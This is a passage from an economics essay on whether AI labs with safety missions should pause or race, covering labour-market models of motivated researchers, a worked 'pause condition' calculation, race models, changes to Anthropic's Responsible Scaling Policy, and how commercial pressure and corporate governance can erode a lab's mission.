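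Asking applicants how much they care doesn't solve the problem, because a motivated worker will accept lower pay, and the employer can cut its offer if she admits how keen she is. Delfgaauw and Dur show that when applying takes time or money, nobody applies unless the employer first commits to a minimum wage. Once it has, applicants who can prove their motivation have good reason to, because doing so improves their chance of getting the job. For an AI lab, a record of low-paid safety research might serve as proof.

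The lower pay also depends on the employer offering something that others lack. Delfgaauw and Dur note that if other firms offer jobs with the same appeal, motivated workers can use those offers to ask for more. When rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, safety-minded researchers have more places to work. The more the race to the top succeeds, the more Anthropic should have to pay people who care about safety, including during a pause.

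### When a richer rival bids for the same people

In Besley and Ghatak's model, mission-driven employers have to pay more when profit-seeking firms become richer and workers are scarce. Suppose a profit-seeking firm gains 0.8 from a successful project, and competition forces it to pay all of this to its worker as a bonus. If fixed wages are zero, the mission-driven employer in the earlier example must then raise b + θ to 0.8 to keep a worker. If the worker shares the mission, her bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the employer's expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A worker who cares only about money would want a bonus of 0.8, which is more than the project is worth, so the employer would have to let her go.

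The mission still saves the employer money, but its staff now have a much larger financial stake in success. Besley and Ghatak see the same pattern in American nonprofit hospitals, which tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance when insurers' managed-care plans spread and competition increased. A lab that answers a rival's bid with shares likewise gives its staff a reason to want a quick release, which might outweigh their wish for a safe one.

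*Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) models a nonprofit and a for-profit that compete for workers without being able to observe their ability or motivation. All the workers would do the same work for less pay at the nonprofit, because they get a mission payoff simply from working there. These payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The results below follow from the paper's formulas if a unit of effort earns the nonprofit 1.41 and costs low-ability workers 1.5 times what it costs high-ability workers.

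| | Rival earns the same from a unit of effort | Rival earns 41% more |
|---|---|---|
| Able workers who choose the nonprofit | 67% | 33% |
| Less able workers who choose the nonprofit | 67% | 44% |
| Nonprofit's pay for an able worker | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Rival's pay for an able worker | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Average mission payoff of able workers at the nonprofit | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The nonprofit raises its pay for able workers by a quarter and still loses half of them to the rival, whose pay doubles partly because it asks for more work. Those who stay care most about the mission, so a lab in this position might more easily get its staff to agree to a pause. But it would have fewer able researchers, and other labs would probably take less notice of what it did.

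The lab could try to match the rival's pay, but the people it won back would be those who care less about the mission. Similarly, in Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer's model, when a mission-driven firm raises its wage and its rival does not, the average motivation of the firm's staff falls, which reduces the quality of its service.

An earlier paper, *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2015), leads to a different prediction. In its model, motivated workers value their own contribution, so they get more satisfaction the more they work. If a unit of effort produces 1 at the mission-driven firm and gives a motivated worker another 0.4 in satisfaction, the firm keeps all its motivated workers, whatever their ability, as long as the rival produces less than 1.4 from the same effort. Once the rival produces well above 1.4, it hires everyone. A lab whose staff felt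 this way might see little sign of trouble while a rival raised its productivity by buying more computing power, and then suddenly lose most of them.

The 2019 model seems to better describe researchers who don't want to work for a careless company, and the 2015 model those who want their own work to make AI safer. A pause would be harder on the second group, because a lab that stopped training would have less for many of them to do. The lab could keep more of them by moving them to safety research, provided they thought it was as useful as their previous work.

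## The view that a safety mission is a reason to race

People who join a lab because they care how AI turns out may conclude that the lab should stay at the front. They expect rivals to build the same technology regardless, with fewer precautions. They think that if their own lab stopped, they would lose their influence over the result and the world would be no safer. Bethany McLean made this replacement argument briefly when she said that other companies would carry on if OpenAI shut down.

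McLean claimed only that stopping would achieve nothing, but Anthropic claims that it could do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a lab that pauses to add safety measures while others go ahead without them. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. In a related argument, Amodei says that when many companies and governments can build powerful AI, a great deal depends on how they build it. Some people outside the labs agree. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thinks a multilateral agreement to slow down is no longer plausible and that racing now gives most people the best chance of a good outcome.

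An arms dealer can use the same argument to defend a sale to a dictator, so the argument can't justify anything without numbers. A lab has to estimate how much influence it would lose by pausing, how much safer the pause would make its own model, and how much more dangerous its rivals are.

### When a pause lowers the total risk

The calculation below is simple arithmetic and does not come from a published model. Suppose one lab will be the first to build an AI powerful enough to cause a disaster. If a careful lab races, it wins with probability p, and its model then causes a disaster with probability r. Otherwise a rival wins, and the rival's model causes a disaster with probability R. The total risk of disaster is pr + (1 − p)R.

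A pause gives the lab time to make its model safer, which lowers r by δ, but it also lowers the lab's chance of winning by Δ. The total risk becomes (p − Δ)(r − δ) + (1 − p + Δ)R. This is smaller than before only if

(p − Δ)δ > Δ(R − r).

This inequality is the pause condition. The left side is the benefit of a safer model, which counts only if the lab still wins. The right side is the harm from passing some of the lab's chance of winning to a more dangerous rival.

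For example, a lab might have a 40% chance of winning the race and a 10% risk of disaster if it wins. A pause would lower those figures to 30% and 6%.

| | Rival's risk is 20% | Rival's risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the safer model | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Harm from a likelier rival victory | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Total risk if the lab races | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Total risk if the lab pauses | 15.8% | 22.8% |

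The lab should pause if it estimates its rivals' risk at below 22% and race if its estimate is higher. Two equally careful labs could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about their competitors. A later section discusses whether a lab can trust its own estimates of r and R.

How much ground the lab loses by pausing matters as much. With rivals at 20%, the lab can give up as much as 11 percentage points of its chance of winning before the pause does more harm than good. With rivals at 30%, that limit falls to nearly 7 points. If a pause would put the lab out of the race, it brings no benefit, because nobody will use the safer model.

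McLean's version of the argument fails when applied to pauses. If the lab is no safer than its rivals, R equals r and the right side is zero. A rival taking its place then adds no risk, so any pause that makes the lab's model safer and leaves the lab some chance of winning reduces the total risk.

### How much the lab cares

A pause also costs money. Call the cost C, and let M be the amount the lab would pay to turn a certain disaster into none. The lab should pause if

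M × [(p − Δ)δ − Δ(R − r)] > C.

If M is zero, the lab considers only the financial cost, so it never pauses at a loss. If M is $1 trillion and rivals are at 20%, a pause lowers the total risk by 0.2 points, so the lab would pay up to $2 billion for it. With rivals at 30%, a pause raises the risk by 0.8 points, so the lab would turn down anything less than $8 billion to pause. If M is $5 trillion, these figures rise to $10 billion and $40 billion. Caring more about the outcome therefore makes a lab more willing to pay for a pause when the pause condition holds, and more determined to race when it fails.

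These sums are small next to what a lab earns. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 was worth about $5 billion. Giving that up for a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would be justified only if M exceeded $2.5 trillion. Someone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone might well set M higher.

A mission can even lead a lab to pay to drop precautions. Suppose skipping some tests would raise the lab's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, and the risk if it wins from 10% to 12%. If the risk when a rival wins is 30%, skipping the tests lowers the total risk from 22% to 21%. At an M of $1 trillion, the lab would pay up to $10 billion to skip them, whereas an owner who wanted only money would pay no more than the commercial advantage was worth. If the risk when a rival wins is 20%, the total risk stays at 16%, and the mission gives the lab no reason to skip the tests.

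### If rivals pause too

When every rival pauses for as long as the lab does, the lab doesn't fall behind. Δ is therefore zero, the pause condition becomes pδ > 0, and a pause that makes the model safer always lowers the total risk. In the example with rivals at 30%, the risk falls from 22.0% to 20.4% even if the rivals don't use the pause to reduce their own risk. If they also cut their risk by four points, the total falls to 18.0%.

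Someone who accepts the replacement argument should therefore still want a general pause and has no reason to oppose a law that imposes one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for federal pauses in AI training in November 2026, when it also delayed the release of its latest model.

Labs could also try to agree among themselves to hold back new models, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and this might look like one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may be enough to deter labs from cooperating on safety, and proposes legislation and official guidance to protect them. An agreement would also have to include every lab close enough to take the lead, because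 one that stayed out would make Δ positive again.

### When every lab responds to the others

The pause condition treats the rivals' risk as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses its precautions in response to the others. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

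A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

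Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

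| Number of teams | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% |

A safety mission could raise or lower enmity. Enmity should be low among people who want AI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, but it is high among people who believe that only they can be trusted with so much power. A race between several teams of the second kind is very dangerous. Enmity also differs from the gap between R and r. A team with high enmity minds losing even if the rival's AI works perfectly, whereas a lab that applies the pause condition minds only because the rival's AI is more likely to fail.

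When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its level of safety is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 if its enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if its enmity is 1. This supports the idea that a careful lab should get ahead so that it can slow down later. But in the model each team's capability is fixed from the start, whereas a real lab has to build its lead and may provoke its rivals while doing so.

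Bova and colleagues add to the model a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. If all the teams pledge half to causes they value as much as their own success, the pledge halves each team's effective enmity. In the race between five teams with an enmity of 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Limits on profit can slow a race if all the competitors accept them.

### What the pause condition leaves out

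Small changes in the rivals' behaviour can reverse a pause's effect on the total risk. If the rivals relax when the lab pauses, and their risk falls from 30% to 28.5%, the pause lowers the total risk from 22% to just under 21.8% instead of raising it. If they start at 20% and rush to exploit the pause, and their risk rises to 21%, the total rises from 16% to 16.5%. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that companies not far behind the frontier would treat one lab's pause as an opportunity.

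The condition also assumes the lab is already in the race, so it cannot justify founding a new lab. In the table above, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 17% when enmity is 0.4, even though the third team is no more reckless than the other two. But Armstrong and colleagues find that an extra team can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters enough. In that version of the model, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

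Finally, some safety research may need frontier models. Karnofsky points out that some dangers may not appear until systems are highly advanced, and that AI itself might greatly speed up the search for solutions. A lab that falls behind could lose the chance to do this work, and its rivals could lose the benefit. With rivals at 20%, losing research that would have lowered their risk by 0.3 points would cancel the gain from the pause. This is a better reason to keep training models than to release them, since a lab that delays a launch can still study the model it has built.

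### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic at first rejected the replacement argument but later accepted much of it. The change shows in its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic would test for warning signs each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

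In a footnote, Anthropic said that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not treat the danger from other companies' models as an excuse for danger from its own. In effect, it compared r with a fixed limit and ignored R and Δ. It made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

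In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. Under the second version of its policy, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

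Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It cites a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on several developers, so one lab's restraint may not reduce it. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns. DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company, so making this argument does not prove that a lab is mission-driven.

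Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

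Karnofsky thinks that meeting the old standards for security against state-backed attackers could have required a pause of years. He argues that in the current political climate, a lab that stopped alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a lab that is winning can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out.

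He also makes an argument that does not depend on rivals. Anthropic's staff knew that if they declared a model dangerous enough, the company would have to stop, so they were under great pressure to find that it was not. He doesn't think their judgments were unreasonable, but any lab that ties a heavy penalty to its own test results will have this problem unless someone else does the testing.

He accepts that it could be right in future for a company to pause alone, but doubts that anyone can define the circumstances in advance. He also does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, which would mean that Anthropic gave up a promise it would not have kept.

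### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
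| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Roughly, the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI must be doubling the pace of AI progress.

The appendix fits the pause condition quite closely. A lab with a clear lead loses little ground by waiting, so Δ is small. If all its competitors are careful, R is low. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the condition is most likely to fail. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before either promise to delay applies, and Karnofsky admits that such evidence is very hard to get. He expects this part of the policy to have little effect, good or bad.

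Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the table does not cover. Anthropic added this provision in April 2026. The policy allows Anthropic to pause but no longer requires it to. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

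### Was it right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, disliked the change at first but came to support it. Their paper, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, considers two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but it would then have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

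They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk while defending a release will attract less attention. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

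Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the truth was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he insists that Anthropic still broke it. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if someone else had already reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small. Now Anthropic is allowed to reach such a threshold first. He fears that the faults of other labs will become a universal excuse for going ahead, and that rivals will become less willing to make sacrifices themselves. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real sacrifice to itself.

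People had made decisions based on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accused Anthropic of using the policy to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss its critics. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though a smaller part than talk of not pushing the frontier. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a promise about the mission motivates recruits only if it is binding. If recruits put less trust in Anthropic's future promises, the company will have to pay them more or accept less motivated staff.

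### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, by contrast, promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it feared that the last stages of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. Felstead quotes the promise as evidence that the labs themselves recognize the problem.

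The promise is useful because it includes an offer to assist. Suppose OpenAI has a 30% chance of winning and a 12% risk of disaster if it does. A careful rival has a 40% chance and a 10% risk, and a careless one has a 30% chance and a 30% risk. The total risk of disaster is 16.6%. If OpenAI stops without helping either rival, and they split its chance equally, the total rises to 19.0%. If it instead joins the careful rival, and the combined lab has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% risk, the total falls to 16.0%. If the combined lab also takes ten percentage points of the careless lab's chance of winning, the total falls to 14.0%.

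In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a merger helps by reducing the number of teams, and a lab willing to join one must have little enmity towards its partner. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to success, and a founder who thinks her own lab is the safest will rarely decide that another qualifies. Stopping would also cost OpenAI's shareholders far more than a pause.

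### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

Some critics think the replacement argument has helped create the race it describes. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that people who have decided the race is better with them in it can never decide to leave. This is logically too strong, because the lab in the first example should pause even though it thinks its rivals are twice as dangerous as itself. But under the pause condition, a lab should never stop altogether while it believes its rivals are more dangerous, because it would give up its whole chance of winning.

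Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less about their working there because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also understood this to be a promise, though many employees dispute that Anthropic broke it. By the spring of 2026, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier. A lab that stays a little behind can study fairly capable models without giving its rivals much reason to hurry, but once it leads, each release puts pressure on them. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

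A careful lab can increase the overall risk by entering the race if it speeds up its rivals enough. Suppose the rivals' risk would have been 18% without it, and it enters with a 40% chance of winning and a 10% risk if it wins. Its entry lowers the overall risk only if the rivals' risk stays below about 23%. If the rivals' risk rises to 25%, the overall risk is 19%, and the world would have been safer if the founders had stayed out. Nobody can observe how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic, or without OpenAI before it, so neither the founders nor their critics can show whether founding these labs raised or lowered the risk.

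## The view that commercial pressure leaves the mission with little force

Whether a lab pauses or races for the sake of safety, it is acting on somebody's concern about how AI turns out. On the sceptical view, that concern gradually stops affecting decisions. In the pause condition, either M, the amount the lab would pay to prevent a disaster, falls towards zero, or C, the financial cost of a pause, grows until M hardly matters. Such a lab would neither pause at a loss nor spend extra to stay ahead of careless rivals, though it would still race wherever that was profitable.

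### Shareholders who prefer caution but sell anyway

A company can come to ignore ethical concerns even if most of its shareholders share them. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) calls this process "amoral drift". In the paper's example, a company can earn $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to strangers. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ votes for the clean option if 100 > 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ > 5/6.

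Suppose all the shareholders feel this strongly, so investors expect the company to stay clean and value it at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy shares at a price that values the company at $120. If he gets more than half the shares, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at $110, and he tells them so. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so she feels no responsibility for it. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold gains because she can buy her shares back for less. If it succeeds, she gets the price based on $120 instead of the one based on $110. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder makes the company dirty at a profit of at least $30.

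Nobody has a reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because it would cost $150 and be worth only $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales assume that people take damage into account only when they feel responsible for it, so even an altruist does better to leave the company alone. Takeovers can therefore make companies less scrupulous but rarely more so.

For a lab, the equivalent of the clean option is being ready to pause. But Hart and Zingales describe the unrestricted takeover market as "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware courts have made it hard for a bidder to pay the last sellers much less than the first. Companies also use poison pills, which in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote, and shareholders who would sell to the bidder might still vote against the takeover. The mission-driven labs would be especially hard to take over, because a foundation appoints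 OpenAI's board and a trust can elect most of Anthropic's.

Amoral drift may continue even without a takeover bidder, because many directors and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximize the share price. Hart and Zingales think this belief is mistaken. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have less excuse for holding it, but Hart and Zingales doubt that anyone could successfully sue these directors for neglecting the mission, since courts rarely overrule a board's business decisions.

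### Staff and suppliers who own shares

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately limited the power of their shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this left them exposed to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large stake in future profits and are indispensable to the company.

A start-up has little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays researchers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. This changes the risks they want the company to take. Suppose a hasty release has a 90% chance of raising a lab's value by 20% and a 10% chance of destroying the lab. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses her job if it fails, so she would rather wait. If she also holds $10 million in shares, she has a 90% chance of gaining $2 million and a 10%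 chance of losing $10 million, an average gain of $800,000. Ordinary shareholders would favor the release too, but the engineer can also press for it by threatening to leave.

OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake when they threatened to leave in November 2023. A sale of employees' shares that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company at zero. Microsoft was an investor and also supplied OpenAI's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to them.

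*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents this account of the crisis as speculation. The account is more convincing about who could block a pause than about the staff's motives, which may have included loyalty to Altman as well as money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also considers giving staff more shares if the lab meets its safety goals. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy goals, so *Amoral Drift* favors an outside referee such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Share awards of this kind typically run for three years, but some dangers could take much longer to appear. A lab could instead sell bonds that convert into shares if it abandons its mission, and use the cash to pay staff, but it would be difficult to find enough investors willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

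### When nobody owns the organization

A nonprofit's mission can change even though it issues no shares. Its board answers to no owners and usually chooses its own successors. *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser 2002) models a manager who therefore worries about the people who can make his job harder. Donors can stop giving, customers can stop buying, and senior staff can obstruct him or complain to the newspapers.

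A nonprofit's manager decides how far to favor the staff's wishes over the donors'. Each concession to the staff costs him donations, which he wants because he likes to run a large organization. Suppose professors want more time for research, and granting it would cost a college $10 million in gifts. A college with a $50 million budget would have to cut a fifth of its activities, but one with a $5 billion budget would lose only 0.2%. Glaeser therefore expects donors to dominate a nonprofit while it is poor, and elite workers to take over as it grows rich. Workers have less power in an ordinary company because shareholders can reward the manager for resisting their demands.

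American universities are Glaeser's clearest case. In the nineteenth century colleges were poor, and the donors and presidents who ran them could dismiss professors almost at will. As universities grew richer in the twentieth century, professors won tenure and taught less. Harvard's founders wanted to spread the Puritan faith, which is no longer the work of its professors. Glaeser finds similar changes in hospitals, art museums and the Catholic Church.

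Yet all four perform their basic missions reasonably well, and Glaeser thinks competition is probably the reason. Doctors who run a hospital for their own benefit still have to attract patients. Competition would do less for an AI lab's mission. It would stop researchers from neglecting the lab's customers, but the people who benefit most from a pause may be bystanders who aren't customers.

The effect of worker control on safety would depend on what the workers wanted. Glaeser notes that staff are often altruistic and share the organization's goals. Researchers who joined a lab for its safety mission might defend it against a less committed chief executive, but those who wanted to build the biggest possible model would push for that. Glaeser also expects a nonprofit that loses income to become more commercial. A frontier lab's income is huge, but its plans cost even more, so it may resemble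 the poor college, which had to please whoever provided the money.

### Competitors with lower standards

According to the replacement argument, a supplier that refuses to cut corners will lose customers to one that cuts them, so competition should lower everyone's standards. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) accept that customers may reward bad conduct, as when patients want a doctor to overprescribe opioids. But they show that tougher competition does not necessarily make the conduct worse.

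Suppose skipping a safety check makes a lab's model worth $2 more to each customer, because it arrives sooner.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per customer | $50 | $5 |
| Extra customers for each $1 improvement in the offer | 2% | 20% |
| Gain from skipping the check, per existing customer | $2 | $2 |

Under strong competition, skipping the check attracts ten times as many new customers, but each is worth only a tenth as much. The two effects cancel because a lab that can set its price freely will choose one at which the values in the first two rows multiply to $1. At any other price, it could earn more by charging a little more or a little less.

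In general, a supplier chooses its ethical standard, a, so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side is the amount per unit sold that the supplier would give up for the good that a slightly higher standard does. The right side is the extra production cost plus the price cut needed to keep customers. The number of rivals does not appear on either side. If the check costs $1 per customer and requires a $2 price cut, a lab that values the benefit at $4 per customer will keep the check however many rivals it has.

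The weight α represents the supplier's concern for ethics relative to profit. In the working paper, Dewatripont and Tirole show that doubling a manager's share of the profit has the same effect on her choices as halving her concern for ethics. Her share therefore plays the same role as d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

A supplier can cut its price only if it has a profit to give up, and nonprofits that sell at cost have none. If the check lowers profit by $3 per customer, a lab that would otherwise earn $5 still earns $2, but one that would otherwise earn $2 loses $1. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that competition leaves the standards of profitable suppliers unchanged but can lower those of nonprofits and of the most ethical companies. When competition is extremely intense, every supplier ends up close to the standard of the least ethical for-profit. A single for-profit entrant is enough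 to cause this in an industry that had only nonprofits.

This part of the theory fits the American nonprofit hospitals that tied managers' pay more closely to financial results as competition increased. Dewatripont and Tirole add that these hospitals also gave financial results more weight when replacing managers, and that they received less from donors. In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) argue that the reassuring half of the theory is rather irrelevant to real economies, because suppliers must break even and so less ethical ones can drive out the others.

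Anthropic's modest operating margin leaves it some profit to give up. A lab whose investors cover its losses may be able to give up more, but only while those investors are willing to pay for caution. Most investors who fund losses expect larger profits later.

The theory's other assumptions fit AI less well. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the cost of a higher standard rises in proportion to sales, but testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. A $1 billion testing programme costs $10 per customer for a lab with 100 million customers and $40 for one with 25 million. If each lab values the programme at $20 per customer, only the larger one will pay for it. Dividing the market among more labs would then reduce testing.

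They also assume that the harm a supplier cares about rises with its sales. But one malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster with a powerful model. If a lab grows tenfold, delaying a release might cost it ten times as much profit while preventing the same disaster, so growth could make it less willing to wait.

Customers must also be able to tell the labs apart if they are to reward the safer ones. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) changes the model so that buyers see only the average conduct of an industry. Suppose customers would pay $10 more for a safer AI model. If one of five labs improves, the average rises by only a fifth as much, so the lab can charge only $2 more. With ten labs, it can charge only $1 more. More competition therefore lowers standards if customers value safety, but raises them if customers prefer labs to cut corners, because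 each lab then gains less from doing so.

### Growth makes a pause more expensive

Growth can weaken a mission even if the founders stay in charge and no rival behaves worse. People who join a small lab for modest pay often care a great deal about its purpose. Once the lab is famous and pays well, it also attracts people who care less, as Delfgaauw and Dur's model of hiring would predict. If 100 early employees each value the mission at $500,000 a year and 900 later recruits each value it at $50,000, the average falls to $95,000. The early employees value the mission as much as before, but most of the staff would now accept only a small pay cut for it.

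Long contracts for computing power also make stopping more expensive. In a hypothetical example, two labs stop training for six months and then resume. One is funded by donations and rents its computers by the month. The other sells its models and has computing contracts it cannot cancel.

| Cost of the same six-month pause | Donor-funded lab | Lab with large commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries during the pause | $30 million | $1 billion |
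| Idle computers | $0 | $12 billion |
| Profit lost because the next model is late | $0 | $5 billion |
| Total | $30 million | $18 billion |

If the pause lowers the risk of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the donor-funded lab should accept it when M is above $15 billion, and the larger lab only when M is above $9 trillion. A founder who valued safety at $1 trillion throughout would therefore pause in the early years and refuse later, without becoming greedier. If the larger lab could put two thirds of its idle computers to good use, the pause would cost $10 billion, and M would still have to exceed $5 trillion.

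The sums look more alike as shares of each lab's resources. If the first lab spends $100 million a year and the second earns $60 billion, the pause costs each lab 30% of that amount. But the first lab needs only the consent of donors who gave money for its mission, while the second has to satisfy shareholders who expect a return and suppliers who expect payment even when it isn't training anything.

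Hart and Zingales write that a founder who wants future managers to pursue profit can load the company with debt or tie managers' pay to profit. Labs sign computing contracts for a different reason, but a large fixed bill also obliges managers to keep earning. Once a lab has paid for the machines, another training run costs little extra, so waiting saves almost nothing. Anthropic originally promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have guarded against this problem if the company had kept enough cash or flexibility in its contracts.

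### Was the mission ever more than advertising?

A more thorough sceptic would say that the mission didn't drift, because it was always a tool for recruiting and public relations. Ponthière and Stevens summarize a general argument for this suspicion from the economist William Baumol. In a perfectly competitive market, a company that spends money on good deeds loses out to one that doesn't, so good deeds survive only where they are profitable, for instance because they attract customers or recruits. OpenAI's mission was profitable in this way if it helped the company hire nine researchers at a discount.

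*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe AI and finds no easy answer. The founders chose a nonprofit partly so that they could control the technology without a duty to maximize profit, and later brought in investors to stay competitive. Founders who sincerely cared about safety might have made both choices, but so might founders who simply wanted to build AI first.

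The usual reply is that a purpose can survive a change of legal form. Hart and Zingales think charitable foundations mostly keep to their founders' wishes, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations can preserve a mission too, especially when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers. Hwang and Lund's examples also support this reply. However, a foundation that gives away money faces little competition, so it can keep like-minded people on its board for decades. Hart and Zingales warn that a business that did the same might be stuck with incompetent managers. Bad management would hurt a frontier lab much more than a foundation.

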